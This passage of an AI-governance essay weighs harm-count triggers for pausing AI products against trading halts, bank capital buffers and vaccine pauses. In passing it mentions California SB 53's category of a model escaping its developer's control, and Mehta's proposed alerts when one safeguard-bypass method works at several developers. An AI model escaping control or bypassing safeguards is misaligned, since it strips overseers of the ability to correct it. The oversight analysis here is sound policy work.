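They tried three versions of the test on American reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination, divided into 29 groups by age and sex. At β = 2, all three versions flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after between 34 and 69 reports, which would have raised the alarm between 22 February and 28 March 2021. Males aged 12 to 17 followed in May, the same month regulators authorised vaccination for 12- to 15-year-olds. This test again had a known answer, and it used reports already filtered for myocarditis.

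The other trial used 2019 mortgage data from three large American lenders. Nobody had filed reports, so the researchers simulated them for applicants the lenders had refused. They counted a refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy level of debt, and they grouped applicants by race, sex and age into 115 groups.

| Who reports most | Reports needed at β = 1.2 | True risk of the group found | Reports needed at β = 1.8 | True risk of the group found |
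| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 × average | 16,425 | 1.98 × average |
| Everyone refused, equally | 519 | 1.65 × average | 9,977 | 1.89 × average |
| Applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 × average | 4,629 | 1.76 × average |

These figures are for the version that performed best overall, which works like a series of bets against the assumption that nothing is wrong. A quicker version sometimes made serious errors. At β = 1.6, when applicants with poor finances reported most, the groups it found first averaged only 1.05 times the normal risk. A small increase in β can multiply the waiting time, so Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low β and raising it.

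The test is limited as an aggregate trigger because it misses harm that falls equally on everyone. If an AI product harms all groups equally, each group files its normal share of reports, and the test raises no alarm however many reports arrive. The test would be more useful for comparing products than groups of people. In the earlier example of fifty assistants, one caused 40 of the 89 incidents. If all fifty had equal numbers of users, that product would have 2% of users and 45% of reports, and the test would flag it quickly. A regulator could then stop one product instead of fifty.

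### When a pause is worth its cost

Once an alarm has sounded, let q be the chance that it is real, L the harm that a pause would then prevent, and C the cost of the pause. If the alarm is real, pausing gains L − C. If it is false, pausing loses C. The expected gain is therefore

q(L − C) + (1 − q)(−C) = qL − C

so a regulator should pause when qL exceeds C. With the limit of 30, q is 0.47, and a pause makes sense only if it would prevent harm worth more than 1/0.47, or about 2.1, times its cost. With the limit of 25, where only 11% of alarms are real, the harm would have to be nearly nine times the cost.

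Suppose a pause costs €60 million and would prevent €100 million of harm if the rise is real. If qL is €47 million, less than the cost of the pause, the regulator shouldn't pause yet. It could wait for another month's count. If doublings last at least two months and the count reaches 30 again, the chance that the rise is real goes up to about 97.5%. Even if the delay has reduced the preventable harm to €80 million, qL is now €78 million and pausing is worthwhile. Waiting is a bad idea when most of the damage happens in the first few weeks.

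L includes only the harm that the pause would prevent, so it is easy to overestimate. A freeze on new assistants leaves the old ones running, and some users of a suspended product will move to an open-weight model. It is also easy to underestimate C, which includes everything people lose while the product is off, such as medical information or help repairing software flaws.

Research on robots shows that a monitor can be good at detecting failures without its alarms being useful to act on. *RESCUE* (2026) assessed monitors that watch AI-controlled robots and raise an alarm when a task seems about to fail. The monitors passed 61 of 75 checks on standard measures of detection and timing, but none of the 15 checks of whether acting on their alarms was better than never intervening. Choosing each alarm threshold to minimise losses didn't help, since in five of eight set-ups the threshold chosen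 this way produced no alarms on new data.

The study shows that a regulator can't justify a trigger just by proving that its alarms are accurate, because the response to an alarm also matters. When the robots tried a scripted recovery instead of stopping and starting again, the excess cost fell by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4. The study doesn't show that intervention is never worthwhile, and stopping a robot has little in common with a national pause.

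When the possible harm is enormous, the rule can justify a pause on very weak evidence. A 1% chance of preventing €10 billion of harm is worth €100 million, which is more than the €60 million cost of the pause. That may be right for a catastrophe, but anyone who wants a pause can justify it by assuming a large enough L, and anyone who opposes it can reject it by assuming a large enough C. A regulator should have to publish its estimates of all three quantities, preferably before an alarm creates pressure to change them.

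### Total harm, harm rate or acceleration

A regulator could cap total harm, harm per user or how fast harm is growing, and the cost rule doesn't determine which. Suppose its limits are 350 incidents a month, 2 incidents per million users a month, and a yearly increase no more than twice the previous year's increase. The same figures can exceed some of these limits but not others.

| Case | Users, years 1 to 3 (millions) | Incidents a month | Incidents per million users | Limit crossed |
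| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A product gets safer and far more popular | 100, 200, 400 | 200, 300, 400 | 2, 1.5, 1 | Total |
| A product loses users and gets more dangerous | 50, 40, 30 | 100, 100, 100 | 2, 2.5, 3.3 | Rate |
| A new kind of harm takes off | 100, 100, 100 | 5, 10, 40 | 0.05, 0.1, 0.4 | Acceleration |

People who favour a limit on total harm think that each victim counts the same, however many others use the product safely. This limit suits harms that fall on outsiders, such as fraud victims who never chose to use AI. But it can also trigger a pause when AI is reducing harm overall, because harm from AI can rise as AI replaces a more dangerous way of doing something.

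A limit on the rate of harm reflects the view that each user is entitled to a certain level of safety, and that more use brings more benefit to weigh against the harm. It allows total harm to grow without end as long as use grows faster. In the case of chatbots and self-harm, the estimated rate fell while the yearly total rose, so the choice between limiting the rate and limiting the total would have decided whether a pause was triggered.

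Basing the threshold on the acceleration of harm is a precaution against future harm. Police, banks and hospitals can adapt to a steady problem but may not keep up with one that grows ever faster. The drawback is that a high but steady level of harm never crosses the threshold, so this approach in effect accepts whatever harm society already tolerates.

Acceleration is also noisier than the total or the rate. To measure it from monthly counts, a regulator takes this month's count, subtracts twice last month's and adds the one before. If independent incidents average a steady 20 a month, a single count has a standard deviation of about 4.5. The variances add up to 20 + 4 × 20 + 20 = 120, so acceleration has a standard deviation of about 11. Regulators would do better to treat acceleration as a reason to investigate and to base pauses on the total and the rate.

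Each version also needs weights, because incidents differ in severity. Gomez and colleagues point out that any severity scale involves value judgements, and that deaths and property damage fit numerical thresholds more easily than distress or loss of dignity. They also suggest adjusting severity for vulnerable people. For example, a chatbot that encourages delusions does more damage to someone who already has psychosis.

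### Tolerances for continuing harms

An ongoing condition has no incidents to count, so a regulator has to track how common it is. Banks expect some fraud losses all the time and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. Gomez and colleagues propose applying the same approach, which they call tolerance-based monitoring, to psychological harm from chatbots. Providers would agree on shared categories of harm, measure them continuously instead of in occasional snapshots, and set tolerances. A sudden spike, a sustained increase or a crossed limit in one category would each require a report.

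A baseline for harm across many systems needs a good deal of data, probably pooled across developers. Unless the baseline is established before the threshold is set, each company ends up choosing its own.

For the largest chatbots, random variation hardly matters. OpenAI's figures imply that about 560,000 ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week. If the cases are independent, random variation is around 750 people a week. A 1% rise, or 5,600 people, would be over seven times that and statistically significant on any of the tests. But a small change to OpenAI's detector could produce the same rise, so the tolerance has to be wide enough to cover changes in measurement, and setting it is mostly a judgement about how much extra harm matters.

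A moving baseline could make such a rule useless, because harm can rise slowly without triggering a pause. Harm that grows 2% a month is never more than about 4% above the average of the previous three months, so it would never exceed a 10% tolerance, even though it would be 27% higher after a year. Fixing the baseline to a particular date avoids this.

A fixed baseline still includes whatever harm was occurring when it was set. If chatbots were already hurting too many people by then, a rule about abnormal changes would permanently treat that level as normal. So a regulator also needs an absolute limit, which monitoring cannot determine.

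### What California's figures define

California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, through a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The California State Assembly gave the same definition in its analysis of the bill. Because of these figures, SB 53 is sometimes mentioned as a law with a numerical threshold for AI harm, but it uses them to define a type of risk.

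The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user

The figures describe a possible future event, and large developers assess its risk against capability thresholds that they have chosen themselves. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", which are defined separately and include some events with a single injury.

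The law does not add up harm across incidents or companies. If AI systems contributed to 60 deaths in 60 separate incidents, or to a thousand frauds of $2 million each, neither total would meet the definition. When a single incident does meet it, the law requires a report but not a pause. A legislature could use the same figures as a threshold for aggregate harm, but it would have to justify them again, because a level of harm that is catastrophic in a single incident may be a normal monthly total for a whole industry.

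### Milder responses below a pause

A regulator can also choose a response short of a full pause. Responses differ in cost and in how much harm they prevent, so the regulator can compare qL − C for each one. In the example above, suppose the regulator could also switch off one risky function, which would cost €10 million and prevent €40 million of harm if the rise is real.

| Chance that the rise is real | Switching off one function | Full pause | Better choice |
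| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11% | −€5.6 million | −€49 million | Neither |
| 47% | +€8.8 million | −€13 million | Switch off the function |
| 97.5% | +€29 million | +€37.5 million | Full pause |

The restriction is worth having once q passes 25%, and the pause becomes the better choice at about 83%. A regulator could set several thresholds based on this. At the lowest, it would have to investigate and publish its findings. At the next, it would restrict particular functions, and only at the highest would it stop deployment. False alarms would then do far less damage, because most would lead only to an investigation. But companies and officials may linger at the lower stages, so each stage should have a time limit. Bank regulators already tie a graduated requirement to a published credit indicator.

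*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates six AI developers, their customers, investors, the press and a regulator over 40 monthly rounds, with language models making some of the decisions. The regulator's response is low when the incident rate passes 0.05, medium when it passes 0.15 and high when it passes 0.25. Its options range from asking for voluntary commitments, through advisories and audits, to sanctions.

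Dave and colleagues don't test those limits. Their code includes a stricter set and a looser one, but every run they report uses the same three numbers, because they were studying how secret test questions affect benchmark scores. The simulated audits are advisory and can't block deployment, so the model has no proper pause to evaluate. The assumed base rate of incidents is 0.20 per developer per round. If the regulator's rate uses the same unit, normal conditions would already be above the middle limit. A version that varied the limits and let the regulator stop deployment would be worth running, though its results would still depend on invented behaviour.

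### Who should choose the number

The best evidence on what experts want comes from Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

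| Who should set thresholds | Mean agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

Of all the statements in the survey, participants disagreed most strongly with companies setting their own limits. The reason is fairly clear from the other answers. Participants agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay within a limit (1.44). They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). They still wanted input from AI companies (1.12) and, slightly less strongly, from the people most affected by the risks (1.04). Support for input from the general public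 was weaker (0.66).

Participants agreed much less on how to justify a threshold. Expert opinion scored 0.63, comparison with other industries 0.61 and cost-benefit analysis 0.59. Participants were neutral about inferring acceptable risk from the risks people take in everyday life, such as driving (−0.02). So the rule that a pause should prevent more harm than it causes has only moderate support, and no other method has clearly more. An aggregate trigger needs a number or a numerical range, but nearly a third of participants neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical or at least numerical ranges.

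These results apply to aggregate triggers only indirectly. The survey dealt mainly with thresholds for individual models, based on computing power, capabilities or estimated risk. Schuett and colleagues never asked participants whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied it. Only 116 people finished the survey. A broad panel could reasonably decide how many injuries a year are too many, or how to weigh the delay of a medical tool against the loss of a fraud victim's savings. But it would be too slow to decide whether this month's 31 incidents are a false alarm. That task belongs with statisticians who publish their method before the data arrive.

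## Trading halts and bank capital buffers as precedents

Finance already has two rules that link a published figure to a response across a whole sector. US exchanges have an automatic trigger that stops trading when share prices fall far enough in a day. Bank supervisors use guided discretion. When lending grows unusually fast, they consider making every bank hold more capital, but they decide whether to do so.

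### How a US trading halt works

A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading on all US stock exchanges after a steep fall in the market. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates those exchanges, made the present rules permanent in March 2022. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022) sets three trigger levels, each a fall from the previous day's close in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies.

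| Level | Fall | Trigger value if the index closed at 6,000 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7% | 5,580 | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 2 | 13% | 5,220 | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 3 | 20% | 4,800 | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

The late-afternoon exception lets the market close in an orderly way at the usual 4 p.m. Levels 1 and 2 can each stop trading only once a day, so after a Level 1 halt the index has to be down 13% before trading stops again.

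The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by the exchanges and several trading firms, describes the process:

1. Before the market opens, a shared data processor calculates the day's three trigger values.
2. From 9:30 a.m., it receives a new value of the index every second and checks it against them.
3. If the index is down 7%, the processor sends out an alert, and each stock's main exchange orders a halt in that stock.
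4. After 15 minutes, the main exchange reopens the stock with an auction, which gathers buy and sell orders and matches them at a single price.
5. Other exchanges wait until the main exchange has reopened the stock.

The 15 minutes is therefore a minimum, and the rules set no deadline for reopening.

These rules were written for the regular trading day, which exchanges are now extending. EconoTimes' *NYSE plans overnight stock trading with 20% price limits* (2026) describes a planned session from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. at the New York Stock Exchange. Bureaucracy Times' *Wall Street Prepares for 23-Hour Trading* (2026) reported that the NYSE's sister exchange, NYSE Arca, would start 23-hour trading on 6 December with revised halt rules.

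### How the thresholds changed

The idea of market-wide trading halts came from the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6% in a day. A presidential task force argued that the chaos had acted as an unplanned circuit breaker, and that exchanges should design one in advance. Exchanges introduced circuit breakers in 1988 and have revised them several times.

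| Year | Index | Falls that stop trading | Length of halt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1988 | Dow | 250 and 400 points | 1 and 2 hours |
| 1996 | Dow | 250 and 400 points | 30 minutes and 1 hour |
| 1997 | Dow | 350 and 550 points | 30 minutes and 1 hour |
| 1998 | Dow | 10%, 20% and 30% | 30 minutes to the rest of the day, depending on the level and the time |
| 2012 | S&P 500 | 7%, 13% and 20% | 15 minutes, 15 minutes and the rest of the day |

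The early thresholds for halting trading were set in points, and share prices kept rising. A fall of 250 points was 12% of the Dow in 1988 but only 4.5% by July 1996, so a much smaller percentage fall could halt trading, even though nobody had changed the threshold. The exchanges raised the thresholds in early 1997, but rising prices soon made them outdated again.

At 2:36 p.m. on 27 October 1997, the Dow was down 350 points, or 4.54%, and the circuit breaker stopped trading for the first time. Trading resumed at 3:06. By 3:30 the fall had reached 550 points, which closed the market for the day. SEC staff later found that the Dow had fallen at least 4.54% on 11 earlier days since 1945, and saw little evidence of the shortage of buyers that would justify a halt.

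The exchanges then switched to percentage thresholds and set them much higher. In the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, the market fell about 9%, just short of the first threshold of 10%, and recovered within minutes. The 2012 revision lowered that threshold to 7%.

A fixed limit on the number of AI incidents would become stricter as use grows, so a regulator that cared about the rate of harm would have to update it regularly, just as exchanges recalculate the trigger values for trading halts every day.

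### The four halts of March 2020

The 2012 thresholds went untested until the COVID-19 pandemic reached the United States, when the S&P 500 fell 7% on four days within two weeks.

| Date | Time of the 7% fall | Lowest point of the day | Close |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
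| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The halt mechanism worked, in that more than 9,000 securities stopped trading promptly and all of them reopened within half an hour of the end of each halt.

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed traders, mainly because prices became less volatile after trading resumed. The SEC examined the same evidence and found it inconclusive. Prices usually swing most at the start of the day, and three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, so volatility would probably have fallen anyway. There was also hardly any trading before those halts to compare with trading afterwards. Only the halt on 18 March allowed a proper comparison, and some securities became more volatile after it. The SEC did accept that the halts had caused no apparent harm.

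The SEC's reading seems right, and the exchanges were assessing their own rule. A 2022 study by their global trade group, the World Federation of Exchanges, was also favourable, finding that returns stabilised and selling pressure eased after the halts. But Investment Executive reported that the same study found wider bid-ask spreads (the gap between what buyers offer and what sellers ask), which make trading more expensive.

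*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used difference-in-differences, which compares changes in an affected group with changes in a comparison group. Just after trading resumed, prices were more volatile and spreads were wider, but trading volume rose and buyers returned to the stocks that had fallen most. The paper concluded that, on balance, the halts helped stabilise the market.

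### China's four-day experiment

China tried a stricter version in January 2016. According to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index rose or fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%.

The circuit breaker rule took effect on Monday 4 January 2016, and the index fell 5% that afternoon. Trading in Shanghai halted from 13:12 to 13:27, according to *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016) from HKEX, Hong Kong's exchange operator. The fall reached 7% later that day, according to Mondo Visione's *China Securities Regulatory Commission Suspends Circuit Breaker* (2016).

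Events moved much faster on Thursday. A second HKEX notice shows a 5% fall by 09:42 and a halt until 09:57. A third HKEX notice shows Shanghai closing for the day at 09:58, about one minute after trading resumed.

The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Notice Of Suspending Implementation Of Circuit Breaker Mechanism For Index* (2016) withdrew the circuit breaker from 8 January, after four trading days, with the regulator's approval. Deng Ge, a spokesman for the regulator, said the mechanism was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good. According to *China suspends market circuit breaker mechanism after stock market rout*, analysts and investors thought the two thresholds were too low and too close together. The thresholds were 2 percentage points apart, compared with 6 between the first two American levels.

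South Korea's rules are closer to the American ones but have been used far more often lately. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) lists the thresholds as falls of 8%, 15% and 20%. The first two stop trading for 20 minutes, followed by a 10-minute auction, and the third closes the market. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reported that the Korean exchange ordered its tenth halt of the year on 6 November 2026, three minutes into the session.

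Korea also has a milder measure, the sidecar, which temporarily restricts computerised program trading. By 30 July the exchange had used it 43 times in 2026 on its main market, compared with 26 times in the crisis year of 2008. Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, reported industry officials' complaint that prices often kept falling until a full halt. But there were only ten full halts by November, so most sidecars can't have ended in one. This doesn't show that sidecars stopped the falls, since many falls end by themselves. A regulator that restricts one AI function before ordering a full pause would have the same trouble telling whether the restriction had helped.

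### The magnet effect

The prospect of a trading halt can speed up the price fall that triggers it. Traders who expect the market to close sell while they can, which pushes prices closer to the threshold for a halt. This is called the magnet effect.

Vereckey's MIT Sloan article, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, summarises a mathematical model in which Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing compare a market with a circuit breaker to one without. Investors can't sell during a halt if bad news arrives, so holding shares becomes riskier when a halt is near. Existing investors try to sell, and the price has to fall far enough to attract buyers willing to take that risk. As the market nears the threshold for a halt, the pressure to sell grows and prices become more volatile, which makes a halt more likely.

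A simple calculation shows how much the extra volatility matters. Suppose a price moves at random with no overall trend. The chance that it touches a level d percentage points lower before the close is about

P = 2 × Φ(−d ÷ σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the price's movement over the rest of the day and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 1 point and the threshold is 1 point away, P is about 32%. If fear of the halt raises σ to 1.5 points, P rises to about 50%.

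The effect is hard to prove because a halt becomes much more likely as the market approaches the threshold, even if nobody is rushing to sell. In the formula, with σ fixed at 1, P rises from about 5% when the threshold is 2 points away to 32% when it is 1 point away. Researchers therefore have to show that trading itself changes near the threshold.

Chen and colleagues looked for such changes in S&P 500 futures (contracts that track the index) between 2013 and 2020. As the market came closer to a halt, volatility and trading volume rose and sharp falls became more likely. Volatility rose faster near the threshold. These results fit their model, but large falls usually come with bad news and heavy trading, so some of the pattern would probably have appeared without a circuit breaker.

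The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect in March 2020. The index fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%, and 12.18% on 16 March without reaching 13%. On all four halt days it also kept falling after trading resumed, which the group took as a sign that the 7% threshold had not itself drawn prices toward it.

That last argument is weak, because the magnet effect concerns the rush before a halt and doesn't require prices to stop falling afterwards. The near misses are better evidence, but there are only two. The morning halts could hardly have revealed a magnet effect, because on each of those three days futures had already fallen by the 5% overnight limit before the stock market opened.

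An SEC advisory subcommittee had taken the opposite view in 2016. It wanted to raise the first American threshold to 10%, citing evidence that selling had intensified near China's 7% limit. The only person who sat on both bodies changed position after seeing the 2020 data.

China's experience is the more worrying of the two, because traders who returned after the first halt knew that a further fall of 2 percentage points would stop them from selling for the rest of the day. On 7 January, that further fall took about a minute. Ordinary panic could also explain the speed, but the rule gave traders a good reason to sell quickly.

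Chen recommends setting thresholds well outside a market's normal swings, and wider in countries where prices are more volatile. He would also look for direct signs that trading has broken down instead of relying on price alone. He saw no obvious signs of this in March 2020 as the index approached the threshold, and thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

An AI trigger could have its own magnet effect if companies rushed out releases before an expected pause. The incentive to rush could be stronger than in a stock market, because a company might lose months rather than the 15 minutes a trader loses.

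### How bank buffers follow lending

Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, their owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the Basel Committee, an international group of bank regulators, added the countercyclical capital buffer, a requirement that can rise and fall with the credit cycle. Banks build up the buffer during a lending boom and can draw on it when the boom ends in losses.

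The guide to its size is the credit-to-GDP gap. This is a country's total private credit as a percentage of its annual economic output (GDP), minus the long-run trend of that percentage. Under the formula in the Basel Committee's 2010 guidance, the buffer is zero for gaps up to 2 percentage points and 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets for gaps of 10 or more. Risk-weighted assets are loans and investments adjusted for how risky they are. Between those limits,

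buffer rate = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

Suppose credit is 150% of GDP and the trend is 144%. The gap is 6 points, so the rate is 2.5% × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.25%. A bank with €200 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another €2.5 billion of capital.

Supervisors don't have to follow the formula, which can give the wrong answer in a recession. If GDP falls by 5% while credit stays the same, the ratio rises from 150% to about 158%. If the trend has only reached 145%, the gap is 13 points, and the formula gives the maximum rate of 2.5%. The bank would have to find another €2.5 billion in the middle of a recession, when supervisors want it to keep lending. A sensible supervisor would ignore the formula and explain why. A rate of AI harm per user can similarly rise without any increase in harm if casual users leave and the heaviest users stay.

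Mehta (2026) points out in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that the gap also can't distinguish a dangerous boom from harmless growth in a country's financial system. Mehta sees the gap's purpose as making supervisors publicly justify their decision by reference to a shared number.

Regulators use the gap between a country's credit-to-GDP ratio and its long-run trend as a guide for setting countercyclical bank capital buffers. A slow enough credit boom can raise the trend as well as the ratio, which keeps the gap small. A moving baseline for chatbot harm would have the same weakness.

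### Mehta's proposal for AI

Mehta wants to apply this kind of supervision to AI systems that developers use inside their own companies for research, testing and production. Developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and few rules cover that use. The supervision could extend to released products in a second phase.

Developers and outside testers would report dangerous abilities, security breaches, signs of losing control and alignment failures to a government clearing house. The clearing house would pass each report to a group of specialists with a response plan ready. Separately, three metrics would determine how strict a developer's controls must be.

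Effective Compute-at-Risk estimates how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing power used in training. A and R are scores from 0 to 1, relative to the highest level in the industry, for the model's autonomy and for how many systems and people it can affect. Mehta's invented example, Model X, has C = 3 × 10²⁶ operations, A = 0.70 and R = 0.15, and their product is 3.15 × 10²⁵. But its developer has disclosed only part of what the model can access, so A could be as high as 0.85 and R as high as 0.25. The regulator uses those upper values and gets 6.4 × 10²⁵, above the 5 × 10²⁵ threshold for the strictest tier. Fuller disclosure might have kept Model X out of that tier.

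Cumulative Red-Team Hours measures how much experts have tried to make the model misbehave. Each tester's hours count for less if the tester depends on the developer or has limited access to the model. Model X has had 1,200 hours from the developer's own team, 400 from a contractor and 80 from a government institute:

1,200 × 0.3 × 1.0 + 400 × 0.7 × 0.7 + 80 × 1.0 × 0.4 = 588

The strictest tier requires 1,000, so Model X fails despite 1,680 hours of actual testing.

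The Alignment Robustness Score, from 0 to 1, measures how consistently a model behaves safely under attack and in long, unfamiliar tasks. Model X scores 0.62, below the required 0.75, so its developer would have to isolate it further from the network, stop it from writing to production software, freeze the number of users and arrange an independent evaluation.

All these thresholds are placeholders, and Mehta reports no experiments. Banks have gamed similar calculations by choosing favourable assumptions. Under the latest Basel rules, a bank's own estimate of its risk-weighted assets can't go below 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's own model gives €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. Mehta proposes standard scoring tables for A and R as an equivalent safeguard.

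### Watching the whole AI sector

Mehta's counterpart to the credit gap is the Capability Surge Index. It tracks how quickly total Effective Compute-at-Risk is growing across the most important developers, how fast scores are improving on standard tests of AI agents, and which dangerous abilities cross declared thresholds. When the index rises, the regulator must publicly decide whether to tighten controls on all these developers, and it can relax them when progress slows.

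The main part of the index measures A and R relative to the industry's highest level, so they don't change if every developer's models become twice as autonomous and reach twice as many people. Only growth in computing power would raise the total. The other two inputs might reveal the increase in autonomy and reach, but an index meant to detect acceleration across an industry should use fixed scales.

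The warning signals shared between companies are more promising. The clearing house would look for problems that could spread through shared model designs, training data, cloud providers, software tools or staff who change employers. It would raise an alert if, for example, the same method of bypassing safeguards worked at two or more developers within one reporting period. A similar rule for break-ins during tests would have produced an alert in the summer of 2026, before the press had connected the cases. Mehta concedes that measurements for most of these links don't exist yet.

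This is not an aggregate trigger for harm. Developers would publish incident counts, but the three metrics and the index measure capability, testing and safeguards, so a wave of fraud through released assistants could leave them all unchanged. Supervisors raise the bank buffer before losses occur and release it once they do, whereas a harm trigger would impose restrictions after people have been hurt.

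Mehta lists four places where the comparison with banking fails:

- Auditors can check a bank's capital against its accounts, but AI capability has no balance sheet.
- Investors and trading partners constantly reprice a bank's risk, and nothing similar happens to an AI developer.
- Credit cycles last for years, while AI capabilities can change within weeks or a few quarters, which leaves supervisors less time to think.
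- A central bank can lend to banks in a crisis, but there is no equivalent rescue if a dangerous AI system spreads.

Mehta also raises a harsher objection, that the ratios and tiers could give false assurance by looking rigorous without the conditions that make them work in banking. The proposed answer is to treat the metrics as hypotheses and test them in pilot exercises. That is reasonable for a pilot, but it does not yet justify using the metrics to decide when to stop a product.

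Mehta suggests that two American agencies run the scheme, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither has the legal power to require safety reports, so the scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot. Mehta also worries that a government could use the reports to spy on developers or punish those it dislikes, and proposes legal limits on how officials may use the data.

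### Testing the trading-halt comparison

The greatest difference between a trading halt and an AI pause is how quickly the data arrive. The S&P 500 is updated every second, and nobody disputes a 7% fall. Reports of AI incidents often arrive late, so harm may pass a threshold weeks or months before a regulator sees it.

The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (MWCB) Working Group compared the S&P 500 with eight alternatives as the trigger for trading halts. It rejected any single tradable product because one large order can briefly distort its price, and preferred an index with many companies and a well-understood method. An AI indicator that depended on one company's account bans would also be vulnerable to distortion from a single source.

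Stopping everyone is also easier in a stock market, because a small number of exchanges follow the same rule and share data feeds and an open conference call. Even so, the exchanges cancelled about 5,000 options trades made after the four halts in March 2020 had begun. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange had to stop futures trading manually, which took about a minute each time, and about 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime.

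AI models run on developers' servers, on cloud services, inside other companies' products and, if the weights are public, on anyone's computer. A regulator could reach the large hosted services fairly quickly, but it might not have a list of the businesses running downloaded models. Exchanges could also cancel the late options trades, but no one can undo bad medical advice after a patient has followed it.

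A 15-minute trading halt does little harm because investors keep their shares and can trade them later the same day. Exchanges can therefore tolerate some false alarms from an automatic rule. An AI pause lasting weeks could leave a hospital or a software team without a tool it relies on, so the evidence for a pause has to be much stronger.

Trading halts and AI pauses would also end differently. A Level 1 halt ends after 15 minutes, whether or not the bad news has stopped, because its purpose is to give traders time to think. Engineers may need weeks to find and repair a flaw in an AI model, and harm figures won't show whether they have succeeded, because a system that is switched off causes no incidents. Exchanges have a similar lack of information during a halt, when shares aren't trading. Since October 2020, futures trading has resumed five minutes before share trading, so that investors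 have some prices to go by. An AI regulator could similarly let a small group of users back first.

Some of the exchanges' practices don't depend on fast data and would suit an AI regulator. The market's data processors rehearse halts four times a year, and the largest trading firms must take part in at least one test a year. After any real halt, the exchanges must send the SEC an analysis within six months. They must also review the rules after any fall of more than 5%, even if trading never stopped. Similar reviews would help an AI regulator learn from months when harm came close to the threshold, and companies would find out through rehearsals whether they could switch a product off.

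An automatic halt could work for AI where the data arrive within minutes. For example, if the largest providers agreed on how to recognise one method of bypassing their safeguards, each could report successful attempts automatically, and all could suspend the affected function for an hour once the total passed a limit. Fraud losses and psychological harm become visible too slowly for an automatic halt. The bank capital buffer is a better precedent for these harms, because supervisors can raise requirements in steps and have to explain their decisions when the indicator is ambiguous.

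## Pauses of vaccines, gene therapy trials and aircraft

Regulators of medicines and aircraft often have to judge whether a handful of bad cases is enough to justify a pause, whereas stock exchanges and bank supervisors start from a published threshold. American agencies had no numerical threshold when they paused a vaccine after six blood clots, halted a class of gene therapy trials after two cases of leukaemia, and grounded an airliner after two crashes.

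### Six clots in 6.8 million doses

Schuchat and Marks (2021), in *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine*, recommended on 13 April 2021 that the United States pause the use of that vaccine. Anne Schuchat was a senior official at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Peter Marks ran the vaccines centre at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). By the previous day, Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses. Six women aged 18 to 48 had developed a clot in the veins that drain the brain, together with a low count of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. The rate was

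6 ÷ 6.8 million ≈ 0.88 per million doses

or about one case in 1.1 million.

So few cases were enough partly because the condition is so rare. If, for illustration, half a case would have been expected without the vaccine, six or more would occur by chance in only about one in 70,000 such periods. Six extra heart attacks would have been undetectable, because if 1,000 vaccinated people would have had one anyway, that number varies by about 32 through chance alone. This is why regulators use sequential tests for common conditions.

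The cases were also very alike. All six patients were women under 50 with an unusual combination of clots and low platelets, and their symptoms began 6 to 13 days after vaccination. The average rate therefore understates the risk to women of that age. If they had received a fifth of the doses, their rate would have been about 4.4 per million.

The illness was severe, and heparin, the usual treatment for clots, may be dangerous for patients with this condition. At 0.88 cases per million doses, the pause could prevent only about one clot for every million doses held back. A better reason for the pause, and one that Schuchat and Marks gave, was to make sure doctors could recognise the condition and treat it correctly.

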